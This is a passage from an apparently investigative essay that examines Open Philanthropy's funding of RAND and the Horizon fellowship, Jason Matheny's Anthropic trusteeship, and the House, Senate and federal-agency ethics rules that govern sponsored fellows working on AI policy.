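CryptoRank reported that Hiday did not directly address the concern about Open Philanthropy's money and RAND's objectivity. In RAND's favor, the year's gifts came to less than 5% of its annual revenue, which ChinaTalk put at more than $350 million. Matheny could also spend the gifts at his own discretion, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's page on an earlier gift, so the funder did not have to approve each project.

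The funder still has influence despite that discretion. Matheny would choose the projects, and Open Philanthropy said it made the earlier gift partly because it thought highly of his past work on technology and security.

In September 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. The resulting article, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, presented Matheny as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI plans. In it, an unnamed former Defense Department official accused him of deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors. The spokesperson replied that Matheny considered a wide range of views essential to good policy and that RAND did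 not approach AI as an existential threat.

The denial about Matheny is compatible with what he reportedly told his staff, because he was talking about RAND's part in the order and the spokesperson was talking about Matheny's. Both statements are true if Alstott and his colleagues dealt with the White House without Matheny, which is believable in an institute of RAND's size. But Matheny had worked in the same White House until 2022, and "no role" would be hard to defend if he had discussed the order's contents with a former colleague there. None of these accounts describes such a conversation, though his emails and calendar could show whether one took place.

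RAND's statements about its researchers can also be reconciled. An official might ask an open question, such as what the government should do about models that could help someone make a weapon, and RAND might propose a reporting requirement in reply. RAND would then have both answered a request and been the first to recommend the requirement. But its emphasis changed from recommendations, which its spokesperson described in 2023, to technical expertise by 2025, when the order was no longer in force and its critics were in power.

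### Assistance, recommendations and drafting

Suppose officials have already decided that companies must report when they train very large models, and they ask RAND how to define "very large". An analyst who explains how to count the calculations used in training is giving technical assistance. If the analyst had proposed the reporting requirement, that would have been recommending a policy. Writing the sentence that sets out who must report, and when, is drafting.

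A person can do any one of these without the others. Government lawyers draft rules they have no opinion on. Alstott recommended policies to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and he could have done so without drafting any of the order. The unnamed researcher's distinction depends on whose idea a provision was, and counting the pages RAND wrote would not show that. RAND might have drafted a lot of text for officials who already knew what they wanted, or heavily influenced the order with a one-page memo.

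People who draft a rule have some power over it, even when the idea is someone else's. A slightly different definition or threshold can bring a company under the rule or leave it out, and busy officials may keep the first workable version they receive. This is a reason to want to see the drafts of the reporting requirement.

Think tanks routinely do all three because officials who have to write rules for a new technology often lack specialists of their own, and researchers want their work to affect what the government does. RAND does much of its work on commission. Cruz's letter lists a 2022 contract in which the Department of Homeland Security paid RAND to develop a research agenda on false and misleading information. RAND's researchers also make recommendations that nobody in government has asked for. In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, two of them advised Congress to consider more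 permanent laws on AI, because a new president could overturn Biden's order.

RAND has offered the Trump administration similar help. Its spokesperson told Fox that much of its analysis concerned parts of the president's AI Action Plan, including AI evaluations, secure data centres, energy, cybersecurity and biosecurity. This makes it hard to describe RAND as an arm of the Biden White House. It is weaker evidence against the charge that RAND has an effective altruism agenda, since people who worry about catastrophic risk also want more work on evaluations and biosecurity.

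In a 2017 talk, while he was director of the research agency IARPA, Matheny openly encouraged effective altruists to consider government careers (Matheny, 2017). Fox quoted him as saying that even "fairly junior positions" could have "incredible influence", and that contractors and think tanks offered another way to affect policy. The former Defense Department official treated the talk as a plan for infiltration. Most heads of think tanks would say much the same about influence, but Matheny was addressing a movement with its own ranking of the world's problems. The talk is evidence of what he hoped such careers would achieve, but it came six years before the order and is not evidence of what RAND did in 2023.

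Private advice is harder to defend than public advice, because people who disagree have no chance to answer it. The public learned details of RAND's work on the order from Politico more than six weeks after Biden signed it. But Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to the Senate subcommittee. If so, RAND's main ideas had been public for nearly six weeks before the signing, and opponents could have argued against them. They could not have known from the testimony that RAND was also helping the White House put such ideas into the order.

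### Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust

In the autumn of 2023 Matheny also belonged to a body that oversees Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to come under the reporting requirements. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the trust's five initial trustees, whom the company's board chose for one-year terms after a year-long search.

The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number was to rise at set dates and funding milestones, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before taking actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on long-range matters, such as whether its leaders had good reason to test new models carefully for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market.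 It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business.

Matheny would not have profited as a trustee if the order had helped Anthropic. The lawyers who worked on the Trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the financial claim attached to its shares was very small. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that the economist Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, it said that trustees own no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time.

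A conflict of interest can come from loyalty as well as money. Anthropic argues that effective safety research requires building leading models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. A trustee who accepts this has a public-spirited reason to want the company to do well. But the Trust's duty is to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' interests against everyone else's, and a trustee who takes that duty seriously might welcome rules that the company finds burdensome. The seat was a possible source of bias, but the direction of that bias is not obvious.

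The Trust may not have had much power at the time. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the required percentages or the Trust agreement. It announced only in 2024, after Matheny had left, that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps as a director. According to a comment under the same post, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board.

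Matheny left the Trust in December 2023. On a company page that another commenter quoted, Anthropic said he had stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Anthropic didn't give the day, so he may have resigned before or after Politico's story. Liberty Nation's account of the story still describes him as a trustee. The story may have prompted him to leave, or he may have decided that RAND's growing work on AI policy made the seat untenable. Another trustee, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

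Cruz was therefore wrong to call Matheny a trustee in September 2024. Readers of Stein-Perlman's post had known since about the end of May that he had left. But Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order, so the mistake does not refute the complaint. If his seat could conflict with RAND's later policy work, it could also have conflicted with RAND's work on section 4. This makes the statement that he had no role in the order more important. If it is true, the person with the tie to Anthropic did not work on the text, although his employees did.

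Open Philanthropy had closer ties to Anthropic than Matheny did. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first fundraising round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner, and he still owned part of it while RAND was working on the order. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

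## Grant records and tax filings

Open Philanthropy described its grants on its website, and American charities and foundations file public tax returns each year. Most of the money in the Politico stories can therefore be traced through public records, but those records are easy to misread. One gift may appear on Open Philanthropy's site as a recommendation, on Good Ventures' site as an award and in the foundation's tax return as a payment, so a reader could count it three times. Databases can also cause confusion because they now list Open Philanthropy's older grants under Coefficient Giving, the name it took in November 2025.

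The most useful document is Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023. The foundation paid out about $321 million in grants that year, much of it for global health, clean air and farm animals. It paid Horizon $11.8 million, RAND $26.7 million and Georgetown University $17.9 million for CSET, together about 18% of the total. It also paid $772,645 to support a position in the chief economist's office at the US Agency for International Development, so it funded expertise inside government on subjects besides AI.

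### Horizon's income from 2022 to 2024

The first cohort of fellows predates Horizon's own accounts. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for it in January 2022, or about $191,000 for each of the fifteen fellows, including the cost of running the programme. Good Ventures' tax return lists several small payments to think tanks on the list of hosts, such as $92,000 to Brookings for "fellowships for artificial intelligence experts". These payments are probably part of the same sum.

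Horizon itself received $11,837,990 from Good Ventures for general support. Databases date this grant to 2023 because the foundation's tax year ended that June, but Horizon must have received it in the second half of 2022. It already had $11.8 million in cash on 31 December 2022, according to tax data republished by Civic Intelligence, a website about nonprofits.

The public copy of Horizon's 2022 return omits donors' names, but the main donor can be identified from the figures. Charities that want the tax status of a publicly supported organization must report how much their largest donors gave above 2% of total support. Horizon's total support was $11,937,990, so the threshold was $238,760, and it reported an excess of $11,599,230. Those two amounts add up to $11,837,990, exactly what Good Ventures paid. The remaining $100,000 matches a gift from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate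 fund under the grantmaker's name. All of Horizon's income in its first year therefore came from funders linked to Open Philanthropy.

| Year | Horizon's income | Horizon's spending | Income traced to Good Ventures or the Action Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,937,990 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | none |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | none |
| Total | $29,381,206 | $9,680,828 | $11,937,990 |

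Horizon's funding in later years is harder to trace. Grantable, a fundraising service that compiles gifts from grantmakers' tax filings, lists three large gifts to Horizon for 2024: $7,527,232 from National Philanthropic Trust, $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable and $300,000 from Daffy. All three sponsor donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The sponsor then reports the grant as its own. Horizon's public return also omits donors' names, so neither side's filing identifies the original donor.

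Some smaller donors gave under their own names. The Guardian of Angels Foundation gave $250,000 over two years, Giving What We Can USA $104,741, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation $75,000, and the Maurice Amado Foundation $25,000. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy named as a supporter in 2023, is missing from Grantable's list. It may have given through a sponsor. If so, at least one of the hidden donors is someone other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

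Grantable lists a 2022 gift to Horizon of $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another sponsor. The income reported on Horizon's 2022 return is too small to include this gift, which is also larger than Horizon's total income for 2023. The entry may have the wrong recipient or year, so the calculation below leaves it out.

Good Ventures and the Action Fund gave Horizon $11.9 million over the three years, so the couple supplied at least 41% of its income. Their share would be 79% if they were also behind every gift from a donor-advised fund, and 98% if they had also given the roughly $5.8 million that has no identified donor. Counting the first cohort's money, which never passed through Horizon's accounts, raises the minimum to 46%.

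The true figure is probably near the bottom of this range. Good Ventures gave its launch grant openly, and it's not obvious why it would hide the next one. The foundation also said on its tax form that it had not given to a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders could advise, although that answer covers only the year to June 2023 and not the couple's personal giving. Other people also had reason to give, because Founders Pledge was telling its donors that Horizon could use more money without necessarily displacing other funders. Some of those donors may have followed Open Philanthropy's advice, which would matter to anyone worried about its influence and not just the couple's wealth.

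A percentage of income also understates the effect of the launch grant, which was larger than Horizon's total spending through the end of 2024. Because Good Ventures had already covered its expenses, Horizon could save other donors' money, and by then it had $19.9 million in net assets, almost four years of spending at the 2024 rate. With reserves that large, Horizon can risk displeasing a donor, but it has a good part of them thanks to Good Ventures, the donor whose influence is in dispute.

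Horizon has a policy of refusing donors who want particular policy outcomes. It also says it takes no government or corporate money, according to a June 2026 profile on fundsforNGOs, a site for charities seeking grants. Refusing corporate money would rule out a donation from Anthropic, but not one from a person who owns part of the company.

### Gifts to RAND

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and Cruz put the figure at $16 million. Both were almost certainly describing the same two gifts, which total $16 million. The first, in April, was for $5.5 million, which Matheny used to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy. The second was for $10.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates it to October.

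Good Ventures Foundation's tax return lists four payments to RAND in the year to June 2023, for $5.5 million, $10.5 million, $10 million and $666,667. If the $10.5 million payment is the October gift, as the matching amount suggests, RAND had the money at least three months before the published date, and so had all $16 million that summer and autumn. That would weaken any suggestion that the gift was a reward for the executive order, which Biden signed at the end of October. Good Ventures may instead have made two gifts of $10.5 million, in which case the total would be $10.5 million higher.

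The remaining $10.7 million was not part of either AI gift. Some of it could have been for biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy also funded, but the foundation described all four payments only as "general support". The return also doesn't give the date of each payment, so some of the money may have reached RAND in 2022. Politico and Cruz may both have understated how much RAND had received by the time its staff worked on the order.

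The $16 million is about 4.6% of RAND's annual revenue, and all four payments together would be 7.6%. Neither figure is evidence that RAND would have been in financial trouble without Open Philanthropy.

The gifts continued after the order, and after Politico's story about them:

| Award date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
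| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a China research centre |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

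These grants total $42 million, excluding the unexplained $10.7 million in the tax return. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records the August 2024 grant, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the May 2025 grant. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* covers the last grant and copies the grantmaker's own description.

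### Gifts at the chief executive's discretion

Open Philanthropy's descriptions of all but the last of these gifts leave the spending to Matheny's discretion. Two earlier grants to RAND were for research questions specified in advance. Open Philanthropy says it recommended a planning grant of $30,751 for the researcher Andrew Lohn to explore ways of checking that AI systems are reliable. Its *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes $103,000 from Good Ventures towards a report on legalizing marijuana, a grant it justified partly by the "potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond".

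A funder that makes a discretionary gift doesn't know in advance how the money will be used. Nothing in the published terms would have stopped RAND's researchers from using it to argue that catastrophic risk was overblown.

But Open Philanthropy knew Matheny's record, and after the first gift it could see how he spent the money. He put one of the 2024 gifts into the same training programme and research fund, and in May 2025 he divided a gift among the same four uses as in October 2023. By then the funder had a good idea of how he would spend its money, even though the choice was formally his.

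Repeated gifts also give the recipient a reason to keep the funder happy. A chief executive who hopes for another $5 million next year may avoid a project that would annoy the donor, even if no one mentions it. No record shows Matheny doing this. A single endowment with no prospect of more would have protected RAND better than seven gifts in two and a half years.

The gifts' small share of RAND's revenue only partly eases this worry, because most of a research contractor's income is tied to work that clients have ordered. Analysts need uncommitted money to study something no agency has requested, and a few million dollars of it can determine which new subjects an institute takes up. Comparing the gifts with RAND's other unrestricted funds, or with the budget of Alstott's centre, would be more informative.

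Later gifts have had narrower purposes. Matheny allocated all $6 million of the August 2024 gift to that centre. Open Philanthropy gave the $10 million of September 2025 specifically for Canary, a project to develop better tests of AI systems, look for dangerous capabilities and share the results with policymakers. The grant agreement determines whether Open Philanthropy can also withhold the second or third year's money.

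### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Unlike Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic could earn him a profit. He invested in early 2021, in a round that raised $124 million, according to the Washington Examiner. He kept his stake until 2025, when he moved it to his charity. By then the stake was reportedly worth about $500 million.

He therefore owned the shares throughout the period that the Politico stories covered, and the later transfer does not remove a conflict that existed in 2023. Even if he already intended to give the money away, he could have kept the shares until the transfer, because intentions and most pledges are not binding.

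It is harder to say whether a conflict remains after the transfer. One view is that none does, because Moskovitz can no longer get richer if Anthropic does well. The $500 million is also small compared with what the couple already give. Good Ventures received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023, and its return lists Moskovitz and Tuna as major contributors. It had assets of $7.9 billion a year later, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. On that view, someone who gives away this much has little reason to skew AI law for the sake of $500 million that he is also giving away.

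The opposite view is that people want money for what they can do with it, and a donor who directs a charity still decides how its money is spent. The $500 million is more than Good Ventures disbursed in the year to June 2024. If a new rule made Anthropic more valuable, the charity could pay for more fellows and more research of the kind that might lead to further rules. This could bias the people involved even if none of them were greedy. A medical charity would have the same problem if it owned a share of a drug's profits and paid the salaries of people at the agency that regulates the drug.

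The second view is more convincing where the charity funds work on AI policy, because the stake and the grants then affect each other. The transfer removed the motive of personal profit, the cruder part of the charge against Moskovitz. Selling the shares and giving away the proceeds would have removed the rest of the charge, but the charity would have missed any later rise in their value.

Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year, according to a public summary of its conflict-of-interest rules. Its lawyers could then require disclosure to whoever approved the grant, an independent review, or recusal. Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board was relevant to the grants to RAND that he recommended, because RAND was working on rules for companies like Anthropic. His disclosure list, and any steps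 the lawyers required, would show how seriously Open Philanthropy took the matter.

The rules mainly address favouritism, such as a grant to a spouse's employer. They are less suited to cases where an unrelated grantee's policy work could change the value of the main donor's investments.

### Instructions and alternatives

Payment records don't show what the funder told the recipient. A grant listed on a tax form as "general support" could come from a donor who had frequent contact with the recipient or none at all. Good Ventures Foundation answered "No" on its tax form to the question of whether it had tried to influence legislation. That answer has some weight because it is a formal statement to the tax authorities. But an executive order is not legislation, so the foundation could have given the same answer whatever it had said to RAND about Biden's order. The grant agreements and related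 correspondence would be better evidence.

The records also don't show what would have happened without the money. Open Philanthropy sometimes estimated this itself. Before the Vermont grant, it judged that RAND would produce some report anyway and that the money would probably make it a better one. This was the donor's own forecast, but it addressed the right question. The published descriptions of the 2023 grants contain no similar estimate.

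Horizon had no other income in 2022, so without Open Philanthropy's money it would probably have opened later or much smaller, though some of its fellows might have reached Congress through TechCongress or AAAS. Officials already knew Matheny and Alstott, and RAND had hundreds of millions of dollars from other sources, so it might have advised the White House anyway. RAND's internal accounts could show which fund paid for the hours its staff spent on the order. Open Philanthropy's gifts paid directly for the disputed work if those hours were charged to the research fund, but had less to do with the order than Politico's headline implied if a federal contract covered them.

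## Rules for government staff paid by outside groups

Politico's October 2023 story covered fellows in Congress and fellows in federal agencies, who work under different rules. Agencies can borrow staff from nonprofits or universities under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, while congressional offices take on fellows under exceptions to the House and Senate ethics rules. The two arrangements are easy to confuse. In a July 2024 letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Senator Ted Cruz cited the story to support a point about agency staff working under the act, although much of the story was about Congress.

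### Assignments to federal agencies

*Title 5* of the U.S. Code lets state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to "governments or universities concerned with public management". An assignment lasts up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by two more. Companies can't lend employees under these rules, so an AI developer can't lend an engineer to the Commerce Department. A qualifying nonprofit can, even if its donors own shares in AI companies.

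Before accepting a nonprofit's staff, an agency checks the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status, according to *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit. Those documents need not name its donors. Once one agency has certified a nonprofit, others can rely on that decision.

The employee must also have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days in a career position. A professor on leave easily meets this condition, but a fellow may not, because fellowship programmes hire people in order to place them elsewhere. Horizon's training lasts about ten weeks, short of 90 days, and a post that ends after a year or two may not count as a career position. The written agreements for Horizon's agency fellows would show which fellows came in under the act and who formally employed them.

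Most borrowed staff stay on the lender's payroll, an arrangement known as a detail. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can repay the lender for all, part or none of the salary. GAO reviewed 53 agreements at four agencies, and in 25 the agency repaid the lender in full, so Cruz's description of the programme as a way to get talent at no cost is often wrong. The Department of Energy asks lenders to bear at least 15% of the cost, and NASA dropped a similar goal because universities couldn't afford it. When an agency repays the lender in full, the lender's donors have not paid for the work, so the cost-sharing terms matter to any claim that a billionaire funded someone's government salary.

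Staff on detail count as federal employees for most ethics laws. It is a crime for them to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of the organization that employs them. They can't take money for representing outsiders before the government, and after they leave, they face limits on lobbying their old agency. GAO's description of the conflict-of-interest law covers the employer's finances but doesn't mention those of the employer's donors.

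Some detailees must file a public financial report and others a confidential one, depending on their duties. A confidential report helps the agency's lawyers spot conflicts, but reporters cannot see it. Officials at the four agencies told GAO that they checked detailees for conflicts just as they check permanent staff, though the National Science Foundation's inspector general had found in 2017 that the foundation needed better controls on such conflicts.

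Each detailee in GAO's review had a federal supervisor. Detailees can lead projects and assign work to civil servants, but they cannot rate, reward or discipline them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) added this limit to its written guidance in July 2022. These outside employees can still do important work, and some worked on policy before 2023. In GAO's sample, one ran AI programmes for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and another advised the Energy Department on nuclear weapons and arms control.

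Central record-keeping is the weakest part of the system. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 people had joined the department under the act between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's personnel database showed one. Agencies must report people they appoint but not people on detail, and all four agencies used only details, so the department had not broken a rule. GAO asked OPM to start collecting the figures, but OPM refused, arguing that this would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. GAO recorded no change as of May 2024.

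In 2023, therefore, nobody could look up how many AI specialists were working in agencies under the act or which organizations had sent them. A journalist or congressional committee had to ask each agency separately. The agencies generally kept accurate records of their own, although the Defense Department could not account for some of its components.

GAO also found that agencies usually arranged assignments through existing partnerships or personal contacts, without advertising, as they had long done. *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*, GAO testimony from 1989, noted that since 1975 agencies had used the act mainly to bring in university staff. A fellowship that invites applications from anyone recruits more openly than agencies usually do.

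### Why the act does not cover members' offices

For IPA assignments, the U.S. Code defines a "federal agency" as an executive agency, a military department, a court or one of several named bodies. Those bodies include some that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or congressional committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with the Library of Congress. On the plain wording, the fellows working for Senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal were not on IPA assignments, and the act's ethics provisions did not apply to them.

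### House and Senate rules on fellows

Both chambers of Congress generally ban private money for official work. The House adopted its ban in 1977, after the commission that proposed it concluded that nobody outside the House should pay for its official business. A 1990 letter, reprinted in the House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022), extends the ban to free labour. Fellowships are an exception if they mainly educate the fellow and do not give "undue advantage" to special interests.

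A university, company or other private organization may sponsor a House fellow. Members can choose their fellows but cannot raise money for a programme that places people in their own offices. The office should not give a fellow duties that would bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or to anyone else the fellow is affiliated with. The House Committee on Ethics gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she works for a committee. This is acceptable if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. That condition is looser than the rule, which also covers indirect benefits.

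Paid fellows must follow the House's code of conduct, but the committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees. It recommends that offices get a promise of good behaviour from fellows. In practice, the member is responsible for what a fellow does.

In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational or mainly a way to get the office's work done. The senator is an odd choice of judge because he or she also gets the free help. A strict judge might have objected to fellows drafting legislation, which Open Philanthropy expected its own fellows to do, but would then have had to object to many other fellowships too.

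The rule most relevant to this dispute is in the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. It bars a fellow from working on issues related to a funder's interest if that funder is a single company, individual or industry that provides most of the money for the fellow's pay or expenses. The page gives figures for 2025, but Tim Stretton's group, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quoted almost the same wording in 2018, so a similar limit was very probably in force in 2023. Elsewhere, the page states the limit more broadly, saying that fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of an outside entity that funds their programme.

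Stretton's objection to fellows working on their funder's policy interests is therefore close to what the committee already tells senators, at least if "interest" includes policy aims as well as financial stakes. The page does not define the term.

The Senate also requires more disclosure than the House. A senator whose fellow works at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks must file the *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), a public form from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics. It lists the amount of outside pay and the sponsoring organization's name. The senator must file again each quarter and when the fellow leaves. A full-time fellow who stays more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

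A fellow's own investments usually stay private. Senate fellows must file a financial disclosure report only if their pay reaches a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 2021) and $150,160 in 2025. Horizon's standard salary in 2023 was $105,000. At that salary, the fellow who came to Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI would not have had to report any shares in the company. Horizon's new senior fellows, who will earn at least $190,000, would be above the 2025 threshold.

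Compliance with even these rules has been poor. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared a list of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 with the forms on file. Only 30% of the fellows had submitted both required forms. About 14% of the reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 left out the source of the fellow's pay. POGO could not make a similar count for the House because it did not require reports.

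### An invented case

Suppose a nonprofit pays an engineer to work in Congress for a year. Most of the nonprofit's money comes from one donor, who owns shares in a company that builds large AI models. The engineer's host asks her to help draft a bill requiring developers of such models to get a licence.

In the House, the member must ask whether the bill would benefit the nonprofit or anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated. She can probably help draft it, because the nonprofit sells nothing that the bill covers and she may never have met the donor. Someone could argue that the nonprofit would benefit indirectly because a richer donor would give more, but the manual contains no guidance on a sponsor's donors. The answer might also depend on how the bill would affect the company. A licence could raise the value of the company's shares by keeping out competitors, or lower it by delaying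 the company's next model.

The Senate restriction covers any issue "related to" the funder's interest, whether the funder would gain or lose. A licensing bill is plainly related to shares in a company that would need a licence. It is harder to decide who the funder is. If the senator counts the person who supplied most of the nonprofit's money, the engineer must stay off the bill. If the senator counts only the nonprofit, the engineer can work on the bill as long as the nonprofit has no relevant interest of its own.

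The first reading fits the wording better, since the committee refers to pay that an individual has "primarily funded", not just pay that comes directly from that person. It also fits the rule's purpose, because otherwise a company or donor could avoid the limit by setting up a charity to make the payments. But it would be hard to apply. The rule might not cover a donor who provided 40% of the budget or one who gave through a donor-advised fund, and a large gift in one year might pay for fellows three years later.

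The other conflict rules would not stop her. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest*, Senate Rule 37.4 bars staff from using their position to advance a bill mainly meant to enrich themselves, their immediate family or a small class to which they belong, and the donor is not in any of these groups.

If she worked instead at the Commerce Department on an IPA assignment and helped with a licensing proposal there, the criminal law would cover her own shares and any financial stake that the nonprofit had. It would not automatically cover the donor's shares. The department's ethics lawyers could still ask her to stand aside to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but they would first have to know about the donor. The disclosure rules would not ensure this:

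| Information | Federal agency | House office | Senate office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sponsor | In a written agreement held by the agency | No public filing under the 2022 manual | In a public report |
| Her pay | Cost-sharing terms in the agreement | No public filing | In the same report |
| Her own investments | Public or confidential report for some posts | No fellowship filing | Public report if her pay reaches the threshold |
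| Her sponsor's donors | Not among the papers the agency must check | Not required | Not required |

The last row shows why the Senate's limit is hard to enforce. A senator could complete every form accurately and still not learn that a single shareholder had paid for the fellow. The senator or the fellow could ask the nonprofit, but neither has to.

Even if the engineer did not work on the bill, the nonprofit could email the senator a complete draft. Senate offices may accept legislative language that outside groups volunteer, but they may not direct those groups to do the Senate's work. The office would at least know that the draft came from an outside group and could treat it as that group's proposal, whereas it might look less critically at a draft from a colleague.

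The case resembles Horizon's position in 2023. Funders linked to Open Philanthropy had supplied all of Horizon's first-year income, and Dustin Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. If senators had to consider the interests of Horizon's main donor as well as Horizon's own, its fellows should have stayed away from bills on the most powerful models, including any that followed from Blumenthal's licensing framework. Otherwise, the fellows could work on such bills without breaking this rule. A letter of advice from the ethics committee, if any host office asked for one, would show which interpretation the committee accepted at the time.

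### Comparable programmes

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, where they are covered by the same House and Senate rules as Horizon fellows. Horizon also places people in agencies and think tanks, and it grew out of a programme whose funder had asked for alignment with its own priorities. How similar the two groups' funding is depends on whether TechCongress has ever relied as heavily on one donor, and on what that donor owned.

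The fellowships of the science association AAAS are much older and have many sponsors. POGO found that more than 30 partner organizations took part in 2018. The partners choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps place them. Some fellows wrote "AAAS" on their Senate forms when they should have named the organization that paid them.

The American Nuclear Society, an AAAS partner, paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 in the year he worked for the Senate energy committee on a large energy bill. The society had lobbied on nuclear provisions that senators added to the bill, and it publicly endorsed the result. Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he had been able to work on the bill and its amendments. POGO concluded that this appeared to violate Senate rules, although it could not tell which sections he had worked on. The society replied that it had an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows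 and followed the law.

In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies had funded some of the association's AI fellows. This is a plainer conflict than the one at Horizon, because a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in AI bills. The Senate's limit applies to money from a single industry as well as from a single company, so several firms could not avoid it by sharing the cost. Horizon says it takes no corporate money, but the Senate committee lists individuals alongside companies and industries, so Horizon's refusal does not settle whether Moskovitz's investment mattered.

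The White House science office had a similar dispute in 2022 over Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Politico reported that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office, where he later became chief of staff. Winters (2022) described similar arrangements for other staff in *Playing Both Sides*, an article for the privacy group EPIC. The office's lawyers urged one person to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Axios reported in *Scoop*, a July 2024 article on Cruz's inquiry, that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

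Both Schmidt and Moskovitz made fortunes in technology, invested in AI and helped pay for government staff through other organizations. Schmidt's position was in some ways more troubling. He had invested in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military, and had chaired a national commission that urged the government to spend more on AI, so he could gain as an investor if the government took that advice. The case against Moskovitz was less direct, since critics had to argue that safety rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. Horizon also had a public application process and published profiles of its fellows, so outsiders could identify them.

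The lawyers' intervention in the science office counts in favour of the agency system, because an agency has ethics staff who can tell someone to give up an outside tie. A senator's office can ask the ethics committee for advice, but if it doesn't, the senator who wants the fellow's help makes the decision.

### Proposed remedies

POGO has proposed that the House adopt the Senate's disclosure forms, that both chambers put the forms online, and that sponsors publish more about their fellows. Stretton set out these proposals in testimony to a House committee on modernizing Congress. The changes would make placements easier to trace, but they would reveal the donor in the hypothetical case only if sponsors also had to name their main funders. POGO noticed this problem in 2018 in a fellowship programme that listed Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute among its sponsors.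 The fellows' forms correctly named only the programme.

The usual objection to fuller disclosure is the paperwork, which was OPM's reason for refusing to count IPA assignments. That is not a strong objection to counting them, since GAO pointed out that the four agencies had promptly supplied complete figures when it asked, apart from some parts of the Defense Department. Naming donors is a more serious problem, because some people give anonymously for reasons unrelated to policy and might stop if they were named. Congress could limit the loss by requiring only the names of donors who provide a large share of a programme's money, or by letting sponsors report names to the ethics committees in confidence.

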